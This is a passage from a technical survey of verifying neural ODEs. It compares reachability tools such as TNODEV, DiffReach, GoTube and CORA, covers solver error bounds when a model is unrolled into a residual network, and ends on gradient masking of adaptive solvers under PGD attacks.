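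The TNODEV paper presents its tool as, to its authors' knowledge, the first sound neural ODE verifier to combine a search for counterexamples, reachability and repeated splitting. This may be true of that exact combination. But the paper's survey of earlier tools omits GAINS, a neural ODE verifier that Zeqiri and colleagues published in 2023, so the survey does not establish that every earlier tool offered only a single reachability computation.

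### Are many loose boxes better than one tight set?

Sayed and colleagues also compared a single call of each tool, without splitting. They measured the size of a set by its geometric mean width, the side length of a cube with the same volume.

| Tool | Spiral: time | Spiral: width | Attractor: time | Attractor: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | 0.30 s | 2.031 | 0.32 s | 0.030 |
| NNV 2.0 | 4.20 s | 0.507 | 2.16 s | 0.040 |
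| CORA | 24.99 s | 0.467 | 12.34 s | 0.022 |

TNODEV was 7 to 14 times faster than NNV 2.0 and 39 to 83 times faster than CORA. On the spiral, its reachable set was about four times as wide as theirs. On the attractor, its set was tighter than NNV 2.0's but looser than CORA's. The widths for NNV 2.0 come from an axis-aligned box around its set, while those for CORA come from the zonotope itself, so the comparison overstates how loose NNV 2.0's set is.

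A single call does not necessarily prove a property, however. TNODEV's fastest complete proof for the nonlinear spiral took 10.8 seconds, longer than one call to NNV 2.0, but Sayed and colleagues do not report whether that call would have proved the property. The same is true of the attractor, where the fastest proof took 35 seconds and an NNV 2.0 call took about 2. Their six benchmarks therefore show that splitting lets a loose method succeed, but not that this works better than calling a tighter method once.

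The only direct comparison of verdicts uses two of the convolutional MNIST classifiers from 2022, both with linear ODE blocks. Both tools analysed the first 50 test images at a perturbation size of 0.5/255, without splitting.

| Method | 676 states: proved | 676 states: time per image | 1,690 states: proved | 1,690 states: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.8 s | 50 | 166.4 s |
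| TNODEV, fast mode | 29 | 2.2 s | 30 | 0.83 s |
| TNODEV, tight mode | 29 | 23.0 s | 30 | 35.9 s |

The fast mode was 5 times faster than NNV 2.0 on the smaller network and 200 times faster on the larger one, but verified 20 fewer images on each. The tight mode uses linear programs to tighten the bounds on the block's input, but it verified no more images than the fast mode, which suggests that the precision is lost inside the block. There the box drops the links between coordinates that NNV 2.0's star sets keep, and the last layer combines hundreds of coordinates.

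At a perturbation size of 1/255, TNODEV verified only 1 of 50 images on each network. In the 2022 experiments, NNVODE verified 96% and 100% of images at that size, but on a different sample.

This experiment tests little of TNODEV itself, because NNV 2.0 handled all the ordinary layers for both tools and TNODEV used the matrix exponential to propagate a box through the linear block. When Sayed and colleagues tried mixed monotonicity on the block instead, they verified no images when all pixels could change. They succeeded only when a single pixel could change, and verification then took about 26 minutes per image.

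### Faster analysis on a graphics processor

DiffReach, which Shen and Chou presented in May 2026, is fast because it runs linear Taylor models on a graphics processor. They compared it with immrax, which also runs on graphics processors but propagates intervals. On the equations of a 12-dimensional quadrotor, immrax was slightly faster, but up to 95% of its runs ended in infinitely large sets. Immrax's bounds remained loose even after Shen and Chou split each starting set into 64 pieces. This is evidence against relying on splitting alone, though the quadrotor's equations come from physics and they did not test TNODEV.

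The timings are far below those of the older tools. On a single RTX 4090 graphics card, one quadrotor took 0.14 seconds. A swarm of six, with 72 state variables, took 0.20 seconds for 100 steps. The swarm's position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. Simulation can miss extreme states, so the true excess is probably smaller. A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder to bound tightly:

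| Robot arm | Horizontal width | Vertical width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulations | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach, no splitting | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

The widths describe where the tip of the arm can be. Splitting removed only part of the excess.

None of these systems is a large neural ODE. The quadrotors follow standard equations of flight. The largest neural ODE that Shen and Chou describe models a robot pushing a T-shaped object. That model has five state variables and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the controllers have hidden layers of the same size. It has many more neurons than the neural ODEs in the NNVODE study, but no more state variables than the attractor.

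Because DiffReach is differentiable, training can use its bounds. Shen and Chou add a penalty to the usual prediction or tracking error:

total loss = error + λ log(1 + V)

V is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over all steps and coordinates, and λ sets its weight. In the paper's tests on the quadrotor and the pushing task, training this way made the sets much tighter and reduced accuracy only slightly. The resulting models are easier to verify, but the method does not help verify an existing model.

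Long time horizons remain difficult. Shen and Chou extended the horizon for a quadrotor with a learned controller to up to five times its original length. Without splitting, 42% of the continuous-time runs gave infinitely large sets. Splitting each starting set into eight pieces along its roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced this to 24%. At the longest horizon, splitting also reduced the typical volume among the runs with finite sets from 18.6 to 6.2 times the sampled volume.

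Shen and Chou also used the tool to plan the movements of a real robot arm, updating the plan about ten times a second. The planner used a network that predicts the next state directly, so this did not test a neural ODE. The guarantee covers only the learned model, and the real object may move differently. Shen and Chou suggest enlarging the sets by an error margin estimated from data, for example with a statistical method called conformal prediction. The guarantee would then hold with a stated probability instead of with certainty.

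## What does a statistical reachable tube guarantee?

Deterministic tools carry a whole set of states through the equation, which becomes slow or imprecise as a nonlinear model gains dimensions. Statistical methods follow individual points and use them to estimate how far every other point can travel. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) proposed one such method, Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR). *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a practical tool. Both return a tube with a stated confidence, such as 99%.

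### Searching for the farthest endpoint

SLR starts from a ball of inputs with centre x₀ and radius δ₀. For each chosen time t, it looks for a new ball around the solution that started at x₀. The radius has to be at least the largest distance any other solution can have from that centre:

m\* = max ‖Φ(t, x) − Φ(t, x₀)‖, over all x in the starting ball

SLR weights the coordinates so that the result is an ellipsoid, but ordinary distance is enough to explain the method. Since the flow maps boundaries to boundaries, the farthest endpoint comes from the ball's surface. The search has five steps:

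1. Pick a random point x on the surface and solve the equation from there.
2. Move x along the surface by gradient steps until its final distance d(x) stops increasing.
3. Record m̄, the largest distance found so far.
4. Draw a cap around each sampled point, within which no solution can end farther away than μm̄. The *tightness factor* μ is a number above 1 that the user chooses.
5. Repeat until the caps are large enough for the chosen confidence, and use μm̄ as the radius.

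If a new sample already lies inside a cap, SLR skips the gradient steps.

To draw a cap, SLR needs to know how strongly the flow stretches distances near x. The *variational equation* describes this:

dF/dt = J(x(t)) F, F(0) = I

J is the Jacobian of the vector field, and F is a matrix that describes how the final state responds to a small change in the starting state. The norm of F is the local stretching factor λ. SLR solves the equation in interval arithmetic to get an upper bound on λ over the whole cap. The cap's radius is then

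r = (μm̄ − d(x)) / λ

In the two-variable example, the starting square fits inside a disk of radius 0.141. Points on the edge of this disk end about 0.052 from the origin at t = 1, and λ is about e⁻¹, or 0.368. With μ = 1.1, the final radius is 0.057 and each cap has a radius of 0.014. Every point in this final disk satisfies the property that x₁ is at most 0.06. With μ = 1.5, the final radius is 0.078, and the result is inconclusive.

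Each sample follows its own path from the start, so SLR doesn't compute each ball from the previous one, and the tube has no wrapping effect. But SLR's interval bound on λ can still become looser over time. A larger bound means smaller caps, so the search needs more samples. The accumulated error therefore slows SLR down but doesn't widen the tube. Gruenbacher and colleagues' implementation took too long even on the Dubins car, a three-dimensional model of a steered vehicle.

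### What the confidence level refers to

The convergence theorem for SLR states that for every γ between 0 and 1, there is a number of samples N for which

Pr(μm̄ ≥ m\*) ≥ 1 − γ

Only the choice of samples is random. The neural ODE is fixed, and the theorem assumes no probability distribution over the inputs the model will receive in use. Neubauer (2023) makes this point in her thesis on SLR and GoTube, *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks*. She published the SLR and GoTube papers under the name Gruenbacher.

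A confidence of 99% therefore means that if someone ran the whole procedure many times with new samples, at least 99% of the runs would produce a ball containing every reachable state. Any particular ball either contains them all or does not. The 99% is not the share of inputs that are safe. Because the method can declare a false property proved, it is not sound by the definition used for deterministic tools.

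According to the documentation in the *GoTube* code repository, the setting γ is the error probability, so γ = 0.1 gives 90% confidence. The factor μ sets the radius relative to the most distant sample. A larger μ makes the caps larger and the search faster, but the tube wider.

SLR calculates its confidence from the sizes of the caps. Let x\* be the starting point whose solution ends farthest away. If a cap covers a share p of the surface, SLR takes p as the probability that the cap contains x\*. For N samples, the probability that at least one cap contains it is

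1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

In the running example with μ = 1.1, each cap covers about 3.2% of the circle, so 143 samples are enough for 99%.

The theorem covers one time t, not the whole tube. Gruenbacher and colleagues state that the guarantee extends to the tube because the tube is a series of sets, one for each time, but the chance of at least one error can grow with the number of sets. With 200 times and a 1% error probability at each, the probabilities add up to 200%, so this bound guarantees nothing. To keep the sum to 1%, a user would have to set γ, the error probability at each time, to 0.00005. The tube also doesn't cover the states between these times, because it contains a ball only at each one.

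### How GoTube replaces the interval bound

GoTube drops the gradient search and the interval arithmetic. It solves the equation for large batches of samples in parallel, using a graphics processor if one is available, and estimates how quickly the stretching factor can change across the surface.

For pairs of random points a and b, GoTube computes

|λₐ − λ_b| / ‖a − b‖

It takes the largest value in each batch of m pairs, fits a probability distribution to these maxima, and picks a high quantile, Δλ. If the stretching factor at x is λₓ, GoTube assumes that it is at most λₓ + Δλ r anywhere within distance r. The cap's radius is the positive solution of

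λₓ r + Δλ r² = μm̄ − d(x)

Suppose Δλ = 1 in the running example. The cap's radius falls only slightly, from 0.0141 to 0.0136.

### Are the estimates rigorous?

SLR's bound is rigorous because interval arithmetic covers every point in a region, sampled or not. GoTube's estimate is not rigorous because its quantile describes typical random pairs, while a safe cap requires a bound that holds at every point inside it.

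Suppose the flow stretches distances strongly in a region covering one millionth of the surface. There is a 98% chance that 20,000 random samples all miss this region. GoTube would then not detect the strong stretching, and its caps could cover the region without accounting for it.

The published GoTube theorem is also weaker than the description by Gruenbacher and colleagues, who say the tube encloses all executions of the system with the chosen probability. The theorem defines m\* through sets of m points in the starting ball, not directly as the maximum over the whole ball. A bound on m randomly chosen points would not cover every solution.

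Even the statement about random pairs requires many samples. To allow for sampling error, the proof lowers the fitted distribution by at least

√( ln(1/γ̂) / 2n ), where γ̂ = 1 − √(1 − γ)

and n is the number of independent maxima. At 99% confidence, the lowered distribution cannot reach the required quantile unless n is at least about 105,000. The GoTube paper shows a 99% tube for the Dubins car computed from 20,000 samples, so the proof does not seem to cover that run.

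Both methods also rely on ordinary numerical solvers to follow the samples, and neither adds a bound on the solver's error to the radius.

### How many samples does it take?

Caps cover a rapidly shrinking share of the surface as the dimension grows. Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that SLR's running time depends exponentially on the dimension. Their bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to

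−ln(γ) (δ₀ / r)²ⁿ

where n is now the dimension and r is a lower bound on the cap radius. Raising the confidence is much cheaper, because γ appears only inside a logarithm.

The table extends the running example to more dimensions, with a flow that shrinks all distances equally. It shows how many samples SLR's formula requires for 99% confidence.

| Dimensions | μ = 1.1 | μ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 27 |
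| 3 | 1,840 | 72 |
| 5 | 246,000 | 408 |
| 12 | 4 trillion | 102,000 |

GoTube nevertheless produced tubes for 12-dimensional models with μ = 1.1 within a one-hour time limit. A likely reason is that most flows do not shrink all distances equally. Samples that end close to the centre get much larger caps, so the calculated confidence rises much faster.

The formula is flawed because it treats the size of a cap as unrelated to its position, when the largest caps tend to be far from x\*. One example is a 12-dimensional flow that preserves distances in one direction and shrinks the others almost to nothing. By a rough calculation with μ = 1.1, the formula reaches 99% confidence after about 1,300 samples. But the resulting ball is large enough only if at least one sample ends at 91% or more of the greatest distance, which has about a 2% chance of happening. SLR's gradient search would find the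 farthest point in this example, but GoTube has no such search and calculates its confidence from the cap sizes without using their positions. The convergence theorem for SLR avoids the flaw by using the same minimum radius for every cap, but this requires far more samples.

Gruenbacher and colleagues accept that the dimension and the type of solver affect GoTube's performance exponentially. But they argue that over-approximation in deterministic tools is a worse problem in high dimensions than the number of samples, because GoTube outperformed those tools "in all cases". Their own results are more mixed, and the largest model they tested had only 16 state variables.

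The shape of the input set is another difficulty. Image robustness usually concerns a box, and the smallest ball containing a box in n dimensions has a radius √n times the box's half-width. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, that factor is 28, so the ball would include many images whose individual pixels change much more than the property allows.

### What the GoTube experiments found

Gruenbacher and colleagues compared GoTube with Flow\*, CAPD, LRT and LRT-NG, a deterministic tool from some of the same researchers. They ran GoTube with μ = 1.1 and took the systems, horizons and starting radii, which Neubauer lists in full, from earlier work on LRT-NG. The table shows the average tube volume at 99% confidence, where smaller is better.

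| System | Dimensions | Starting radius | Horizon | GoTube | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator | 2 | 0.01 | 9 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ (Flow\*) |
| Van der Pol | 2 | 0.01 | 40 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ (Flow\*, LRT) |
| Dubins car | 3 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.026 | 0.045 (Flow\*) |
| Robot arm | 4 | 0.005 | 40 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ (LRT-NG) |
| Cardiac cell | 2 | 0.0001 | 10 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ (LRT-NG) |
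| Cartpole, LTC network | 12 | 0.0001 | 0.35 | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ (LRT-NG) |
| Cartpole, CT-RNN | 12 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ (LRT-NG) |

The last two systems contain continuous-time neural networks. On these, the volumes make GoTube's advantage look larger than it is, because a volume ratio of about three million in 12 dimensions corresponds to a tube roughly 3.5 times narrower in each direction. On the five classical systems, GoTube was ahead on two, tied on one and behind on two.

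GoTube's clearest advantage was over longer horizons. It computed tubes for both cartpole models over a 10-second horizon at 95% confidence, while the bounds from all four other tools became infinite or undefined. On the Dubins car, its tube covered 40 seconds, whereas LRT-NG, Flow\* and CAPD failed at around 20 seconds. GoTube's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of time steps.

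GoTube also produced tighter tubes than LRT-NG from larger starting sets. For the robot arm with a starting radius of 0.05, GoTube's average volume over 2.5 seconds was 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 9.4 × 10⁻³ for LRT-NG. At the original radius of 0.005, LRT-NG was tighter for the first 3.5 seconds and GoTube was slightly tighter after that.

A smaller tube is better only if it still contains every solution. Deterministic tools guarantee that it does, but GoTube's tube could be smaller because it misses some solutions. Gruenbacher and colleagues do not report testing how often GoTube's tubes miss solutions on systems with a known reachable set.

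### Why did another comparison find GoTube slow and loose?

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues included GoTube in their 2022 comparison and reached a much less favourable result. These are the times in seconds for the nonlinear models, using the longest horizon for the attractor and the smallest input set for the spiral:

| Model | Horizon | GoTube | NNVODE | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, 2 dimensions | 10 | 106 | 47 | 59 |
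| Attractor, 5 dimensions | 10 | 140 | 7.5 | 28 |
| Cartpole, 12 dimensions | 0.1 | 183 | 68 | 3.2 |
| Cartpole, 12 dimensions | 1 | 1,591 | 404 | 14 |
| Cartpole, 12 dimensions | 2 | 3,066 | 835 | 35.5 |

GoTube also produced the largest sets in most cases. It gave no result for the linear spiral, possibly because its formula for the cap radius divides by Δλ. A linear flow has the same stretching factor everywhere, which makes Δλ zero.

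The two comparisons used different settings:

| | GoTube paper | 2022 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness factor μ | 1.1 in the tool comparisons | 1.5 |
| Confidence | 90%, 95% or 99% | 99% |
| Hardware | 12 virtual processors and a graphics processor | Desktop with an Intel i7-7700, no graphics processor listed |
| Other tools | LRT-NG, Flow\*, CAPD, LRT | NNVODE, JuliaReach, Flow\* |

The larger μ explains much of the looseness. With μ = 1.5, every ball's radius is at least 1.5 times the largest sampled distance, however many samples GoTube takes. For the same largest distance, raising μ from 1.1 to 1.5 makes the volume of a 12-dimensional ball about 41 times as large. A ball also fits a long, thin reachable set poorly.

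But a larger μ should make GoTube faster, so it cannot explain the long running times. The hardware probably contributed, since GoTube relies on parallel computation. The time step of 0.01 also mattered, because GoTube had to compute 200 balls for the two-second cartpole run. Each ball took about 15 seconds, compared with about 0.14 seconds on the five-dimensional attractor. This hundredfold difference is consistent with rapid growth in the number of samples, although the cartpole's equations also take more computation to solve.

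Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did little tuning, so GoTube could probably have done better. However, the GoTube paper offers little evidence against their timings. It claims a speed advantage, but its experiments compare volumes and horizons and give no running times for the other tools. The experiments also leave out JuliaReach and CORA, the software that NNVODE uses for nonlinear blocks. GoTube's long horizons therefore show an advantage only over the four tools in that comparison. Neither study tests JuliaReach and GoTube on the 10-second cartpole with the same hardware and comparable tightness.

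### A guarantee for most inputs

A much simpler statistical guarantee needs no stretching factors or caps. It uses N independent samples from a chosen probability distribution over the inputs and records the largest final distance, m̄. The chance that more than a share ε of the inputs end farther away than m̄ is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, because all N samples would have to miss those inputs. With 4,603 samples, we can be 99% confident that at most 0.1% of inputs end farther away than m̄. The number of samples needed does not depend on the dimension.

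Conformal prediction, which Shen and Chou suggest for covering a learned model's errors, gives a related guarantee about new inputs that resemble the sampled ones. Such guarantees suit a system whose inputs come from a known distribution, but they offer little protection against an attacker, who can search for an input in the remaining 0.1%.

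## Can a neural ODE be replaced by an ordinary network and verified there?

If the solver takes a fixed number of steps, those steps form an ordinary network that a standard verifier can analyse. The proof covers the points the solver computes. It also covers the exact flow if the property holds by a margin larger than a known bound on the solver's error, so the replacement is more useful when that bound is tight.

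### Unrolling the solver

An Euler step of length h computes x + h f(x), which is a residual block. The first example in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a block of this form that adds 0.1 times the output of a small ReLU network to its input. α,β-CROWN bounds the result for every input between −1 and 1. The tool also supports tanh, so it can take an unrolled solver for the two-variable example as input.

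More accurate solvers unroll in the same way because, as Zeqiri and colleagues observe, each step is only a weighted sum of network evaluations. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, RK4, uses four:

k₁ = f(x)
k₂ = f(x + ½h k₁)
k₃ = f(x + ½h k₂)
k₄ = f(x + h k₃)
next state = x + (h/6)(k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄)

An adaptive solver does not unroll into one such graph, because its steps depend on the input.

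The depth of the unrolled network is the number of steps times the evaluations of f per step times the number of layers in f. For their pushing task, Shen and Chou used a vector field with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so each evaluation has three linear layers and 128 activations. Unrolling a field of this size over twenty Euler steps would give 60 linear layers and 2,560 activations, while twenty RK4 steps would give 240 linear layers and 10,240 activations. The copies of f share their weights, but the verifier has to bound each activation in each copy separately.

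Verification time can grow faster than the network. To relax an activation, the verifier needs a range for its input. Li and colleagues explain that, among the simple methods, back-substituting separately from each activation to the network's input gives the tightest range. An activation in the tenth step then requires a pass through all ten steps. For each activation in f, a ten-step network requires back-substitution through 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps in total, and a 100-step network requires 5,050.

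### Why repeated relaxation loosens the bounds

With h = 0.1 and ten steps, the two-variable example becomes a network with 20 tanh units. A verifier can enclose each unit's tanh on [−0.1, 0.1] between the parallel lines 0.9975x ± 0.000083. The starting point determines all 20 deviations from the line 0.9975x, but the verifier treats them as independent, so its bounds allow every deviation to take its worst value at once. Looser bounds after one step also widen the input ranges for the next, which moves the lines further apart.

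Here the final bound on x₁ loosens only slightly, by at most about 0.00007. If the starting box were ten times as wide, the lines would be at about ±0.055, and the same ten steps could loosen the bound by about 0.04. Splitting the input set or the units' ranges can remove some of this looseness.

Precision also depends on how many steps the verifier analyses together. In the simple reachability procedure that Li and colleagues describe, the tool bounds one step and uses the resulting box as the input set for the next, which brings back the wrapping effect. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), a study of neural control loops, contrasts this "concrete" analysis with a "symbolic" one that keeps several steps in a single problem. Symbolic analysis is less conservative but scales poorly. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) unrolls a chosen number of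 steps at a time, as a compromise between the two.

For the two-variable example, the choice decides whether the verifier can prove that the unrolled network keeps x₁ at or below 0.06:

| Steps analysed together | Upper bound on x₁ after ten steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0997 |
| 5 | 0.070 |
| 10 | just under 0.0499 |

The true maximum for the unrolled network is 0.0498, so linear bound propagation through all ten steps loses almost nothing.

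### How far is the network from the exact flow?

From the corner (0.1, 0.1), the ten Euler steps end about 0.0056 away from the exact solution. The error is the same from the other corners, by symmetry, and smaller from starting points closer to the origin.

A proof cannot rely on a few sampled errors. The usual bound, which Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, extend to vector fields that vary with time, follows the error from step to step. Each step makes a new error of at most ½h²C, where C is the largest second derivative of any solution. It also carries the old error forward, multiplied by at most 1 + hL, where L is the Lipschitz constant. In the proof by Sander and colleagues, the error eₙ after n steps therefore satisfies

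eₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 + hL) eₙ + ½h²C

For N steps of length 1/N, this leads to

error ≤ C (e^L − 1) / (2NL)

In the example, L is about 1.416 and C is about 0.281. With N = 10, the bound is 0.031, between five and six times the actual error.

Most of the excess comes from the factor 1 + hL, which is 1.14 here and increases the bound on earlier errors by 14% at every step. But this vector field pulls solutions together, and an Euler step inside the starting box multiplies distances by at most 0.906. Using that factor in the recursion lowers the bound to 0.0094. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) uses the same property for a class of contracting residual systems, where a step of length h multiplies distances by at most 1 − μh and μ measures the strength of the contraction.

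The difference grows with the time horizon. At T = 10, the textbook formula would require more than 150 million Euler steps to reduce the margin to 0.009. The bound that uses contraction stays below 0.015 for steps of length 0.1, however long the model runs.

A more accurate solver can reduce the error with fewer activations. Two RK4 steps of length 0.5 contain 16 tanh units and differ from the exact solution by about 0.0002. Proving that the error is this small is difficult because RK4's error depends on higher derivatives of the vector field, which a tool would have to bound for the whole network. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) proves that a learned neural ODE keeps a prescribed accuracy for every step size below some threshold. That threshold depends on the Runge–Kutta method's error constant, which commonly depends on the Lipschitz constant and the horizon.

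### Enclosing the error in a set

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, replace the single number with a set of possible errors. They compare the exact flow at t = 1 with one Euler step of length 1. By Taylor's theorem,

Φ(1, u) = u + f(u) + ½ f′(x\*) f(x\*)

where f′ is the Jacobian and x\* is the state at some unknown time between 0 and 1. The last term is the error. Nobody knows x\*, but it lies in the reachable tube, so a bound over the tube covers it. To verify the neural ODE, their procedure goes as follows:

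1. Compute an over-approximation of the neural ODE's reachable tube from t = 0 to t = 1.
2. Bound ½ f′(x) f(x) over every state x in the tube. This gives the error set.
3. Compute an over-approximation of the residual network's outputs.
4. Add every possible error to every possible output. If the enlarged set lies inside the safe set, return "safe", and otherwise return "unknown".

The same error set, with its sign reversed, also bounds the residual network's output when the neural ODE's output is known to lie in a given range. Suppose one coordinate of the error lies between −0.01 and 0.06. If the residual network's output lies in [0.30, 0.50], the neural ODE's output lies in [0.29, 0.56]. If instead the neural ODE's output lies in [0.30, 0.50], the residual network's output lies in [0.24, 0.51]. In both directions, the published procedures transfer only proofs of safety, although a violation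 also transfers if it exceeds the safety limit by more than the error.

Sayed and colleagues' derivation needs one correction. They state Taylor's theorem with a single time for the whole state vector, but in general each coordinate needs its own. Their computed bound still holds because in the last step they enclose the errors in an axis-aligned box, which covers each coordinate separately.

The first step already requires running a reachability tool on the neural ODE, although Sayed and colleagues, in their later TNODEV paper, call the approach complementary to direct reachability because it can reuse any neural network verifier. The final set in the tube contains every output, so one could check the property on that set directly. The method is therefore useful only when a crude tube is good enough to bound the error but too loose to prove the property.

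The two-variable example is such a case. No solution leaves the starting box, so the box can serve as the tube, but it is too wide to prove that x₁ ends at or below 0.06. A single Euler step does not prove it either, because its output and the error can each reach about 0.1, for a total of 0.2. With ten steps, the error term for each step is ½h² f′(x) f(x), which is at most 0.001 in each coordinate. One can account for this error by adding 20 extra inputs to the states of the unrolled network, two per step, each between −0.001 and 0.001. The exact solution is then one of the paths this larger network can produce. The extra inputs raise the bound on x₁ by about 0.0083, to 0.058, which proves the property for the exact flow.

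### What the experiment found

Sayed and colleagues tested their method on one example, a five-dimensional attractor with tanh units. The property constrained only the first two coordinates, which had to lie in [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.85] at t = 1. CORA divided the reachable tube into 20 time ranges. The researchers bounded the error over each range with a separate zonotope, then enclosed all 20 zonotopes in a box. No coordinate of the error exceeded 0.064 in absolute value.

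The margin was small enough to transfer the proof in both directions. It was necessary because some sampled outputs of the neural ODE lay outside the set computed for the residual network. The study gives no running times and does not show that the transfer saves work over analysing either model directly. It also assumes a smooth vector field that does not depend on time. Sayed and colleagues think ReLU would work in theory, because the method needs only bounded derivatives.

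The five-dimensional volume of their error set is about 16 million times smaller than that of the set from the bound by Sander and colleagues. This corresponds to a box about 28 times narrower in each direction on average. The largest error in any coordinate is ten times smaller, 0.064 against 0.64. Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, repeats the 16 million figure without mentioning that it compares volumes in five dimensions.

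That factor of ten comes from applying a formula for many steps to a single step. With L = 3.62, the formula multiplies the one-step error by (e^L − 1)/L, or about 10, to allow for errors that grow from step to step. A single step has no earlier error to grow, so setting e₀ = 0 and h = 1 in the recursion gives ½C, with no exponential factor. The older proof therefore already yields 0.064 here. The set-based method adds a separate range for each coordinate instead of one worst value for all five, which accounts for a factor of about 160 in volume, or a little under 3 in each direction.

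### When is the margin too large?

The margin has to fit between the verified bound on the unrolled network and the limit in the property. For the two-variable example, where the limit is 0.06, the method of bounding the error matters more than the network verifier's precision:

| Network and error bound | Margin | Bound on x₁ for the exact flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Euler step, error set over the box | 0.100 | 0.200 | unknown |
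| Ten steps, textbook formula | 0.031 | 0.081 | unknown |
| Ten steps, using contraction | 0.0094 | 0.059 | proved |
| Ten steps, error added at each step | 0.0083 | 0.058 | proved |

The textbook formula would also succeed with about 35 steps, but it would require 70 tanh units. In the attractor experiment, however, a margin of 0.64 on each side is wider than the whole safe set in both coordinates, so the older bound could not have proved the property, no matter how precise the rest of the analysis was.

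For some trained models, a tighter bound would not help because the network and the exact flow behave differently. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (2020), an earlier version of *ResNet After All?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues trained neural ODEs with various step sizes and then tested them with more accurate solvers. On two synthetic tasks and two image datasets, models trained with sufficiently small steps kept their accuracy, while those trained with large steps became much less accurate. The large-step models had learned to use their solver's error, so a correct robustness proof for the unrolled network may provide little information about the ODE.

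Ott and colleagues also describe how far two solvers can differ without changing a classifier's label. If the last layer gives the same label to every state within distance e of one solver's final state, any solver whose final state differs by less than e will produce that label too. This distance varies between inputs and is smallest near a decision boundary. An error margin that is harmless for most images can therefore make the result inconclusive for those near a boundary, which are the hardest to verify.

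Starting from an existing residual network is harder still, because its layers usually have different weights. The corresponding equation then changes with time, and the error bound depends on how fast it changes. Sander and colleagues give an example in which the weights alternate between 1 and −1 and each layer adds the square of its weight, divided by the number of layers. For an input of 0, the network outputs 1 and the neural ODE obtained by linearly interpolating the weights between layers outputs 1/3, however many layers there are.

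## Does a proof about the exact solution cover the program that runs?

A proof about the exact solution does not automatically cover the program that runs. In the two-variable example, the largest value of x₁ under the exact flow at t = 1 is about 0.0509, so the exact flow satisfies a limit of 0.06. A program that takes a single Euler step of length 1 violates that limit, returning x₁ = 0.0997 from the corner (0.1, 0.1). Conversely, a program that takes ten Euler steps never returns x₁ above 0.0498, so it satisfies a limit of 0.0505, which the exact flow exceeds.

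"The model" can therefore mean three different things:

- the exact flow of the differential equation
- the solver's computation in real numbers, with its finite steps but no rounding
- the floating-point run, in which the computer rounds almost every result to a limited number of digits.

The main families of methods prove things about different items on this list:

| Method | What a proof covers | What is missing for the floating-point run |
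|---|---|---|
| CORA, NNVODE, Flow\*, JuliaReach | The exact flow | Bounds on the solver's error and on rounding |
| Mixed monotonicity, as in TNODEV | The exact flow, if the tool solves its bounding equations without error | The same, plus a bound on the error in those equations |
| SLR and GoTube | The exact flow, at a stated confidence and if the sampled solutions are exact | The same, plus a bound on the error in the samples |
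| A fixed-step solver unrolled into layers | That solver's computation in real numbers | A bound on rounding |
| GAINS | Every step sequence of one particular adaptive solver, in real numbers | A bound on rounding |

The proof still needs a bound on the solver's true error at the final time. An adaptive solver's tolerance does not provide one, because it limits only an estimate of the error in each step.

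### How adaptive solvers hide weaknesses from attacks

The choice of solver has already misled people about robustness. Researchers often estimate a classifier's robustness by attacking it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, keeping each within ε of its original value. Several studies found that neural ODEs resisted PGD better than ordinary networks did.

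Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, traced much of this resistance to the solver. They had designed an ODE block with a stability guarantee and put it in place of the first layer of an image classifier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it seemed to withstand PGD better than a network trained specifically against attacks. They then trained versions with different solvers and attacked them with ε = 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

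| Block | Solver | Accuracy without attack | After 20 PGD steps | After 1,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised | Euler, fixed steps | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilised | Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilised | Dormand–Prince, adaptive | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Euler, fixed steps | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 87.78% | 0% | 0% |
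| Ordinary neural ODE | Dormand–Prince, adaptive | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |

The first three rows share the same stabilising design, so the design alone cannot explain the difference. Huang and colleagues attribute it to *gradient masking*. A small change to the image alters the solver's error estimate and therefore its step sizes. This disturbs the gradient that PGD follows, so the attack fails to find adversarial images that do exist. They report that the solvers did not stop CW, an attack that uses a more robust gradient, or SPSA, an attack that uses no gradient.

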